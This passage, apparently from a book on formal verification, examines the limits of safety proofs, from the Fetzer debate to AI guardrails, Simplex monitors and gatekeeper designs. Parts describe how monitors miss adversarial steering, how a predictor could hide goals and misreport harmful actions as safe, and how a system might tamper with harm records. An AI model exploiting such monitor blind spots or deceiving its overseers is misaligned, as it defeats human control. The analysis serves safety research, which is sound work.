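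2. They write both the program and its specification in terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program will meet the specification. It therefore connects two descriptions based on the same model.
4. The machine acts in the real world, including everything the model leaves out.

At Thule, a specification based on the designers' model would have left out the Moon just as the program did, and the proof would have succeeded. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call such results "relative consistency". He still thought the proofs were useful, because writing one forces people to make their model explicit.

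Simulation doesn't solve the problem, since a simulated attack takes place in the same model. According to Smith, nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. The branch of logic called model theory deals with how descriptions relate to models.

Every model leaves things out. Smith argues that only some of these omissions matter, and that the proof doesn't show which ones.

### Fetzer's claim and the replies

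In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. He argued that we can deduce what an algorithm does, but we can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

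In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a furious letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists accused Fetzer of attacking a position nobody held, since researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. They added that his reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made such a promise when he wrote that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

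Hoare's sentence also contained the words "in any given environment", which the logician Jon Barwise left out when he quoted it in his account of the dispute. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and in his later answer to a reader who complained about the omission, Barwise distinguished two meanings of "environment". Hoare's claim can be true if the word means a mathematical description of the surroundings, but Fetzer's objection applies if it means the surroundings themselves.

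Other critics thought Fetzer's argument went too far. Barwise reports a letter in which Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) treat verification as a physical science that makes accurate predictions. They thought a real logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference is unimportant, and that denying any useful connection between the two would also make physics impossible. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal asked to comment, described a proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent. They held that observation can refute the claim that a program will run correctly, but nothing can prove it.

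Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a shorter refutation. Any program on any hardware provably meets a specification that is always true. This is a counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible, but it doesn't show that a specification forbidding overdoses can be verified. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

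Fetzer's critics are right that a proof can be useful without giving certainty. Engineers rely on physics without being certain of it, and a bound on a probability already allows for some failures. But Fetzer's premise still stands, because none of these critics gives a proof that connects the model to the machine. In a later summary of the debate, Fetzer (1990) presented the issue as how much confidence a system needs. Formal assessment alone might be enough for a computer game, but not for radiation therapy. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, who had signed the angry letter, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

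Barwise added that the size of the gap depends on what is being modelled. For computers it is usually small, because people design them to behave like their mathematical descriptions. He thought a computer, or even the solar system, was easy to model compared with a computer's surroundings, which include users with their own beliefs, wishes and habits. A program can therefore compute exactly what its designers intended and still be wrong for the place where people use it.

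### How much an omission can cost

The machine that can be Working, Degraded, Finished or in Catastrophe is certified to have a failure probability of at most 0.00011 per job. Suppose the real machine can also go straight from Working to Catastrophe, with a probability of 0.00001 each hour, because of something the modeller never considered. A job takes about 100 hours, so this adds about 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 to the failure probability. The true probability is then about 0.0011, ten times the certified bound.

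The result depends heavily on a number that is missing from the model:

| Unmodelled chance of catastrophe per hour | Happens on average once in | True probability of catastrophe per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 114 years of work | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 11 years of work | 0.0011 |
| 0.0001 | 14 months of work | 0.01 |

The certificate is the same in every row. If the modeller had included the extra transition at 0.00001, one update would have raised the value for Working from 0.00011 to about 0.00012, and the checker would have rejected the certificate. Because the model omits that transition, the checker correctly accepts the certificate. Trials might also miss the problem, since 1,000 jobs have a 37% chance of all finishing without this kind of catastrophe.

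The machine was required to meet a limit of 0.0002. To claim that the real machine meets it, the engineers need reason to believe that everything they left out of the model causes a catastrophe at most once in a million hours.

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how such omissions add up over time. Over the pump's three-day treatment, an ε of one in a million lowered the probability that the model is right at every step by only 0.43%. Over a million steps, the same ε lowers it to about 37%. A million steps take almost two years at one step a minute, but less than 12 days at one a second. To keep that probability at 99% over a million steps, ε has to be about one in 100 million.

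The other 63% is the probability that the proof's assumptions fail at some point, after which the proof no longer limits what can happen. This is not the probability of a catastrophe, because a system can survive many errors in its model. Real errors also tend to cluster. A model that is wrong about snow is wrong throughout a snowstorm but may be right for the rest of the year. More runs therefore avoid errors altogether than if the same number of errors were spread evenly, but the runs that include snow rely on the model where it is least accurate.

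### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to a whole safety argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

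If the chance of a flaw is 1% instead, the total is about one in 100,000. The proved one in a billion makes up only about 0.01% of that, so replacing it with one in a trillion would barely change the total. A 1% chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted.

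Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk even though the true risk could also be lower than reported, because there is hardly any room below one in a billion and almost any other value raises the average. Their formula also depends on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which they admit is very hard to estimate. The formula therefore shows that the proved figure may be irrelevant, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

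A proved bound can be wrong because of an error in the theory, the model or the calculation. A small, formally verified checker can make an error in the calculation very unlikely, but it does not check the theory or the model. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

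Errors can also survive expert review. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State started up, physicists calculated that the probability of its destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Part of their evidence was that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the planets and stars we observe. Tegmark and Bostrom later pointed out a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but the accelerator had been running for five years before anyone knew that.

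### Sixteen bugs in verified software

These calculations use invented or very rough error rates. For software, there is some direct evidence about where proved systems fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

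| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data |
| Specification | 2 | Changing seven lines of IronFleet let it carry out the same request twice, and it still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | One of IronFleet's tools could approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood |

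The tool in the last row went wrong when the program that searches for proofs crashed. The tool read the first message, which counted only errors found in the proof, and stopped before the second, which reported the crash. This program crashed in the version that IronFleet's developers distributed because they had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers messages reliably, but the code sent them by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds as long as communication works as the proof assumes. That is correct, but an ordinary network does not meet this assumption. Verdi had a bug in code generated directly from the proved part. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server could run out of memory and crash, because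 the proof did not cover memory exhaustion.

Fonseca and colleagues spent over eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other. They found none in the verified systems, but counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the failures came from the assumptions around them, as Smith and Barwise would lead us to expect. However, the study covered only three verified systems, all research prototypes.

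This kind of gap is manageable because engineers know where to look for it. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to a few hundred lines, and the researchers' automated tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. People who maintain verified software already test it this way. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the kernel's functions are the ones people wanted.

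### A camera replaced by a table

No manual lists everything a camera may see, whereas the ways an ordinary communication network may affect a message are documented. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this problem in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The researchers wanted to know the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

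Modelling every possible image was out of the question, so they removed the camera and the network from the model and put a table of error rates in their place. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer and counted its mistakes. The table for the aircraft's heading, which they divided into three classes, looks like this:

| True heading | Network answers 0 | Network answers 1 | Network answers 2 |
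|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Class 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Class 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws the network's answer at random from the row for the true heading, the controller acts on that answer, and the aircraft moves. The result is an ordinary Markov chain that PRISM can analyse. The chain's size doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, so the method can be used with networks that are too large for neural network verifiers.

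However, the bound now depends on a test record. The 0% in the table means TaxiNet never made that mistake in 2,101 images. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%, even if future images resemble the ones tested. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images. But these intervals, like the table, require the images to be independent samples from a fixed distribution, an assumption the researchers state explicitly.

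Changes in weather or lighting can invalidate a proved bound. In a follow-up study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light but only 53.87% of those taken in the dark.

Pooling the bright and dark images would hide the difference in accuracy and also understate the chance of several errors in a row. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway after five consecutive wrong estimates, and half of all journeys take place in the dark. A table based on an equal mix of images gives an error rate of about 27%, so the probability that any given five consecutive estimates are all wrong is 0.27⁵, or roughly 0.15%. In the dark, the probability is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. The average over bright and dark journeys is then about 1%, nearly seven times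 the pooled figure. The pooled figure is too low, even though the mix of images matches the mix of journeys, because its calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas darkness makes them likely for a whole journey.

Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate table for each condition and derived bounds that hold however the conditions alternate. This handles the change from bright to dark, but an expert must first name the conditions and supply images of each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the tables provide no basis for predicting the error rate when snow covers the centre line.

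### When nobody can list the states

Driverless cars face the same difficulty on public roads. Suppose one reaches a stretch of freeway closed for construction, where highway patrol cars are holding back traffic.

Car designers expect roadworks, and a modeller could easily add a "lane closed" state. But closures come in countless arrangements of cones, signs, vehicles and people, and police officers can improvise new ones. For example, a patrol car holding back traffic may look much like a slow car that is safe to pass.

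A system is *open-world* if nobody can list in advance all the states and events that matter to its safety. The orchard game is closed, because its rules list everything that can happen. The servers that Fonseca and colleagues studied are nearly closed, because documents describe what networks and disks may do, even if programmers overlook parts of the documents. The warning station at Thule, an aircraft on a taxiway and a car on a freeway are open.

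Leaving an event out of a model is a different problem from not knowing its probability. Nondeterminism can cover every pattern of button presses on the pump, but only if the model includes the button. The designers at Thule could not have allowed for an unknown frequency of moonrise signals, because their model had no such signal. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. People can check this against the rules of a closed system, but in an open system they can't confirm that the list of effects is complete. They can only discover omissions, usually when something goes wrong.

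Engineers can count catastrophes caused by events outside the model, even if they can't name those events in advance. If the machine works for a long time without such a catastrophe, this is evidence that they are rare, but the evidence has the same limits as any other test record. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that unmodelled events destroy the machine less than once in a million hours takes three million hours of operation without such an event. That is about 340 years for one machine, or four months for 1,000 machines, provided that the conditions they work in stay the same.

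## Keeping a bound valid when the model is incomplete

Nobody can confirm that a model of an open-world system includes everything that matters, but engineers can look for bounds that remain valid despite some errors in the model. They can use a set of models instead of one, weigh rival theories by the evidence, monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, or restrict the system to environments simple enough to model.

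### A range for each doubtful number

The bound of 0.0001 for the machine that can degrade assumed that a working machine degrades with probability 0.0001 in any hour. Suppose the engineers can defend only a range, from 0.00005 to 0.0005. If q is the true value and the operator always continues, the probability w of an eventual catastrophe from Working satisfies

w = q × (0.01 + 0.99 × w) + (0.99 − q) × w

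The solution rises with q, so the worst case is q = 0.0005, which gives a bound of about 0.0005. This bound holds for every q in the range, but it is five times the earlier bound and exceeds the limit of 0.0002.

An MDP in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions, instead of just one, is a *robust MDP*. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. An agent picks the actions, and an adversary called "nature" picks the probabilities from the set. If the designers control the actions and V(s) is the probability of failure from state s, the checker repeats the update

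V(s) = min over actions a, max over allowed distributions P, of Σ P(s′) × V(s′)

If someone else controls the actions, the minimum becomes a maximum. Both PRISM and Storm can solve robust models, including the special case of interval MDPs, such as those produced by dividing a continuous space into cells.

Designers can also use the calculation to decide what to change. If the machine starts a repair automatically, the worst case over the whole range is only about 0.00005. The machine would then meet its limit even if it degraded once in 500 hours.

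Ranges can make a bound too high when several of them depend on the same unknown. Suppose a share x of a supplier's valves stick open when they fail and the rest stick closed, with x somewhere between 10% and 90%. A leak happens only if one valve sticks open and the next sticks closed, which has probability x(1 − x), or at most 25%. A checker that picks each probability separately can assume a 90% chance of each and get 81%. Tracking the dependency avoids this, but Suilen and colleagues explain that such dependencies affect how hard the problem is to solve. They also distinguish models in which the unknown probabilities stay fixed from those in which they can change at every step. Allowing changes gives a bound that also covers probabilities that drift within their ranges, for example as a machine wears out.

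Ranges cover only the transitions in the model. Engineers can partly address this by adding a transition from Working straight to Catastrophe, with a probability between 0 and e per hour, to represent everything they haven't thought of. For a 100-hour job, this raises the bound by about 100 × e. Engineers still have to justify the value of e, though they don't need to name the missing events.

### Leaving people's behaviour open

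Any particular probability for what a person will do is hard to defend. Treating the person's behaviour as nondeterministic is safe, because the bound then covers someone who panics, learns from experience or wants to cause harm. Letting the machine's operator choose freely between continuing and repairing raises the bound only from 0.00001 to 0.0001.

If the control panel also has a switch that turns off the cooling and destroys the machine, an operator who is allowed to do anything could press it, so the bound becomes 100%. A driverless car has the same problem if its model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. The bound would become very high almost any time the car passed a busy pavement at a useful speed.

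Modellers can compromise by assuming an upper limit on how often people do dangerous things. If operators press the switch by mistake with probability at most one in 10 million per hour, these mistakes add only about 0.00001 to the bound. But the limit has to come from records of real operators, and it doesn't cover sabotage. It may also stop being correct once people get used to the system, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars.

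### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A range gives the same standing to every value in it, even those that fit the evidence badly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead weigh theories about the world by how well they predict what happens. Their method works like this:

1. List the possible theories and give each a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
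2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the weights to add up to 1 again.
3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
4. When an AI system proposes an action, find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. Block the action if this is above a set threshold.

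Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure in step 4 is not below the true probability of harm at any time or for any action.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, like the proof for supermartingale certificates. If the true theory generates the observations, 1 divided by its weight never rises on average. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is above α, and the true theory passes the test in step 3 because the combined weight can't exceed 1. The highest figure among the remaining theories is then at least as high as the true one. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent or to come from an unchanging distribution.

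Suppose there were 1,000 theories with equal starting weights, and three of them now have practically all the weight:

| Theory | Present weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.0999 | 1% |
| C | 0.0001 | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.2%. With α = 0.001, the method drops C and gives a bound of 1%. But 99% confidence requires α to be below 0.01 × 1/1,000, or 0.00001. At that level the method keeps C, and the bound is 60%.

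This caution is useful in untested conditions. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour on every training level, so more training data doesn't change their relative weights. A guardrail that included both theories would allow for either behaviour when the coin was moved.

The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If the designers at Thule had listed a thousand theories about missiles and radar noise, none of them involving the Moon, more data would not have helped. The safe value of α also depends on the true theory's starting weight, and nobody knows which theory is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later proposal by Bengio and others, gives simpler theories more starting weight, halving it for each extra bit in a theory's description. If the true theory takes 100 bits more than the simplest one, its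 starting weight is at most about 10⁻³⁰, and 99% confidence requires an α of about 10⁻³² or less. The guardrail would then have to allow for theories that the evidence has almost ruled out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game with ten possible actions. The average reward for each action depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and each of the 1,024 possible strings was one theory. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 steps.

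Across 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, but sometimes had both lower rewards and more explosions. The theorem applies only when α is very small. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, even 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005.

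Risk can also build up over a whole game even when the risk of each action is limited. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

As long as the records of past harm are accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes *recorded* harm" make the same predictions, so observations can't distinguish them. If α is low enough, both theories probably stay on the list. A system could then avoid tampering with the records, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

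### Scientist AI

A computer can check 1,024 theories one by one, but it can't check every theory about the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes searching for theories with a "Scientist AI", which would generate ones that explain the data and use them to estimate probabilities, without having goals of its own. To guard another AI system, it would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one of them. If that probability was too high, it would reject the action, and a simpler AI with narrower guaranteed limits might take over.

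The proposal compares searching for theories to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. No one can be sure they have found every mountain without visiting every spot. If the search misses the theory that predicts a disaster, the computed probability may be too low, so the guardrail computes an estimate rather than a bound.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, published a formal safety argument for the design in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals and wrongly reports that harmful actions are safe. To prevent this, the training data mark the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The main theorem is

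P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R and C are defined over all possible predictors, grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's fraction. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the strength of the bound depends on how small C and R are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

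They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would cause serious harm only if it misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the number only as an illustration. As with the pump's two safeguards, though, the result depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it misjudge all these messages, R would be at least one in a million.

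Even a very small C × R would not bound the probability of harm in the world, because the theorem defines "dangerous" by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. It does not establish whether those data reveal the relevant hazards. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. LawZero proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

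The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer when the risk is too high, and the analysis is based on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice. This assumption suits a system that answers questions, but a vehicle at full speed needs a safe alternative action when the guardrail blocks the original one.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers often handle incomplete models with the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. A high-performance controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor switches to a simpler, verified backup when the system gets close to danger. The monitor can also switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. Aerospace engineers have used such arrangements in flight control and spacecraft.

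The engineers don't have to prove anything about the high-performance controller. They need a set of states, the *safe region*, and three results about it:

- From any state in the region, the backup keeps the probability of failure at or below p.
- The monitor switches early enough that nothing the main controller does before the next check can take the system out of the region.
- The sensors and the switch work well enough for the monitor to do this, except with probability at most m.

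If the backup takes over k times, the probability of failure is at most k × p + m. This bound holds even if the failures have a common cause.

Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at no more than 20 metres a second, and its backup controller brakes, slowing the vehicle by 8 metres a second every second. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup once an obstacle is within 27 metres. On ice, where braking might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres a second every second, stopping takes 100 metres and the monitor switches much too late. The backup's guarantee also comes from a model, which here assumes a dry road.

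The engineers could assume ice at all times and switch at 102 metres, but the vehicle would then spend much of its time braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a less conservative method for mobile robots. The system calculates the safe region for the present conditions as the robot runs, and chooses among several backup controllers. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation. Such a system must still recognise the present conditions correctly, because a vehicle that mistakes ice for a wet road will brake too late.

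The backup should also be a different kind of system from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to design faults that several learned components share. For example, a second neural network trained on the same images may miss the same obstacle. Even a simple backup doesn't help if the monitor relies on the camera that caused the main controller's error.

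### How much a monitor can detect

A monitor can also check whether the model still fits what is happening. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends giving a learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold.

In the infusion pump's model, a patient presses the button with probability 1/20 in any minute. To detect patients who press twice as often, a monitor can start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 2 after each minute with a press and by 0.947 after each minute without one. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at the higher rate divided by its probability at the assumed rate. If the assumed rate is right, the score stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the patient presses twice as often, the score typically reaches 100 after about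 220 minutes. The pump then has to be safe without a valid bound for almost four hours, unless its designers accept more false alarms.

Errors in the probability of a rare event take far longer to detect. The same kind of test would need about 11,400 hours, or 16 months of continuous work, to detect that a machine degrades with probability 0.0005 per hour instead of 0.0001. Pooling records from 1,000 machines with the same fault would cut this to about 11 hours.

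No other test could do much better within a single job. The two rates differ by 0.0004 an hour, so they lead to different events in only about 4% of 100-hour jobs. Because an alarm can respond only to events, one that goes off in 1% of jobs when the model is right can go off in at most about 5% of jobs when the machine degrades five times as often. A wrong probability for a rare event can therefore make a bound invalid long before any monitor could reliably detect the error.

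Some situations look the same to the sensors however long the monitor watches, as the Moon and an attack did at Thule.

Detecting unfamiliar camera images is also difficult because almost every image is new in some way. A monitor that rejected all new images would almost never let the system run, so the monitor has to accept images that resemble the training data in the ways that matter. Either a person has to decide which ways matter, or a program has to learn them from examples. An engineer can use a light sensor to detect darkness because darkness is a known problem, but can't design a similar check for a problem nobody has thought of.

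A monitor that judges images one at a time also can't detect a change in how often each kind of image occurs. If a planner or an attacker keeps steering the system towards images that the monitor accepts but the controller misreads, the controller's error rate can be far higher than it was in testing without setting off an alarm.

### Restricting the world

Engineers can leave the model as it is and keep the system in conditions that the model describes well, by restricting the operational design domain or changing the surroundings.

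Restricting the domain helps a lot when most failures happen in known conditions. For TaxiNet, the taxiway network, the probability that five given consecutive heading estimates are all wrong is about 2% in the dark but only five in a million in bright light, if errors are independent once the lighting is fixed. Restricting the system to bright light makes this failure about 4,000 times less likely, but it also rules out half of all journeys if half take place in the dark.

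People or sensors must be able to enforce the limit. Suppose one journey in 10,000 enters thick fog without anybody noticing, and the engineers know nothing about how TaxiNet performs in fog. Then they can't prove a bound below one in 10,000 for all journeys, which is 20 times the figure for bright light. Conditions can also change during a journey, so the system needs a safe way to stop when they do.

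Railways change the train's surroundings. Rails remove the need to steer, fences keep most people and animals off the track, and signals divide the line into sections. A signalling system that lets a train into a section only when it is empty has relatively few states, so a model checker can cover every combination of trains and signals. The model omits most of the world, but the fences and signals keep most of what it omits away from the trains. Level crossings are a weak point because they let road traffic onto the track, and the guarantee about signals doesn't cover a lorry stuck there.

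Similarly, the infusion pump could accept only sealed cartridges that the factory fills with one drug at one concentration. A nurse could then no longer defeat both safeguards at once by typing in the wrong concentration. The engineers would still have to show that nothing else makes the safeguards fail together before claiming a bound near one in a million. The hospital could also no longer use the pump for other drugs.

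Dalrymple's programme thesis for Safeguarded AI gives up many uses of AI by starting with narrow applications, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where teams of people can audit the world model. Dalrymple hopes that AI systems with quantitative guarantees can deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI while research continues. In his simplified model of competing developers' choices, that could be enough for them to agree to the restrictions if the research takes less than 15 years.

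## Applying the method to powerful AI systems

A controller that balances an electricity grid has a narrow purpose, but the AI system that designs it may have very broad abilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to use such an AI system without having to trust it. In their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, nothing the AI produces may affect the world until a proof shows that it meets a safety specification. ARIA calls this kind of arrangement a *gatekeeper*.

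### Proposing, proving and checking

For the grid, a gatekeeper could work like this:

1. Engineers write a world model of the grid and a specification, such as "over the next day, the probability of a blackout is at most one in 100,000". AI systems can help with the drafting, but people audit the result.
2. A powerful AI system proposes a controller.
3. The same system, or another one, searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
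4. A small program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the controller runs the grid for a day, while a monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong and can bring in a backup. If the proof is invalid, the controller never reaches the grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" for both the part that searches for a proof and the part that checks it. As with certificates, only the checker has to be trustworthy. It can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, which people can read in full.

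Older proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI limit the channels it can act through, for example by only letting it answer questions. A gatekeeper can instead let through any kind of output that comes with a valid proof.

The one-day limit makes the proof easier and shortens the time people rely on the same model, so the chance of an error in it has less time to build up. Renewing the proof every day helps only if people also use the monitor's data to correct the model.

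### How much of the world to model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None stated |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its test results |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models generated by machine learning | Tests of whether it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
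| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, possibly machine-made | Human experts have audited all of it |
| 4 | A simplified model of physical reality | A proof that it allows everything the laws of physics allow |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No trust needed |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for the near future. At level 2, people compare the machine's models with ones they already know, which reveals little about phenomena nobody has studied. At level 3, experts examine every part, so their reading time limits the size of the model.

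A model at level 4 is an overapproximation of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that today's best physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the main difficulty is the enormous amount of computation required. They suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Engineers often connect such layers with measurements, but level 4 would require proofs instead. For example, engineers design a pump's rubber seal using measured properties of the rubber, without solving the equations for its electrons.

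Level 5 works for properties of an output alone. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns the same items in the right order, whatever the world outside the computer is like.

Requiring a probability limit to hold in every possible world doesn't work for harm. In one possible world, a hidden bomb explodes if the AI system does anything. If the system acts with probability q, the probability of harm in that world is q, so a limit of one in a million allows only systems that act with at most that probability. Even a system that never acts would fail if the specification counted all harm, because in another possible world the bomb explodes unless the system does something. A useful system can pass the gatekeeper only if somebody rules out these worlds, and a list of the remaining worlds is a world model.

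Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of sensors, for example, and weaker ones of social behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a separate scale. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to programs that study a system's internal states to find inputs that make it fail. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input only if they ran forever. At level 8, a formula gives the share of cases still uncovered when the program stops, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider this the lowest level that can give strong guarantees. Kong and colleagues' test at a million random points was similar to level 8, because it left a small part of the space in doubt. A sound bound, at level 9, leaves no such gap within the model.

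A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on the other.

### A bound on harm, word by word

As an example of a specification, Ammann suggests an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. One way to write this is

P(someone is harmed who would not have been if the system had done nothing) ≤ p

The comparison keeps the system from being blamed for harm that would have happened anyway, such as a heart attack in a patient who was already ill.

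Suppose a trial finds that 1% of patients with an infusion pump have a dangerous complication, compared with 2% of similar patients without one. The pump halves the risk, but the trial doesn't show how many patients the pump harms. It might prevent half of the complications and cause none, in which case the probability in the specification is zero. Or it might prevent all of them and cause new ones in a different 1% of patients, in which case the probability is 1%. No trial can settle this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the pump.

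In general, if the probability of harm is a with the system and b without it, then

max(0, a − b) ≤ P(harmed with the system but not without it) ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

A sound bound has to use the upper end of the range, here 1%, unless the world model rules that value out. Proving a bound of one in a million would require a causal model detailed enough to show what would have happened to patients without the pump.

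A simpler specification would require only that the total risk not rise by more than p (a − b ≤ p). Trials can test this, and the pump passes easily. But a system that protected two patients by injuring a third would also pass. Choosing between the two specifications is an ethical decision that can't be settled mathematically.

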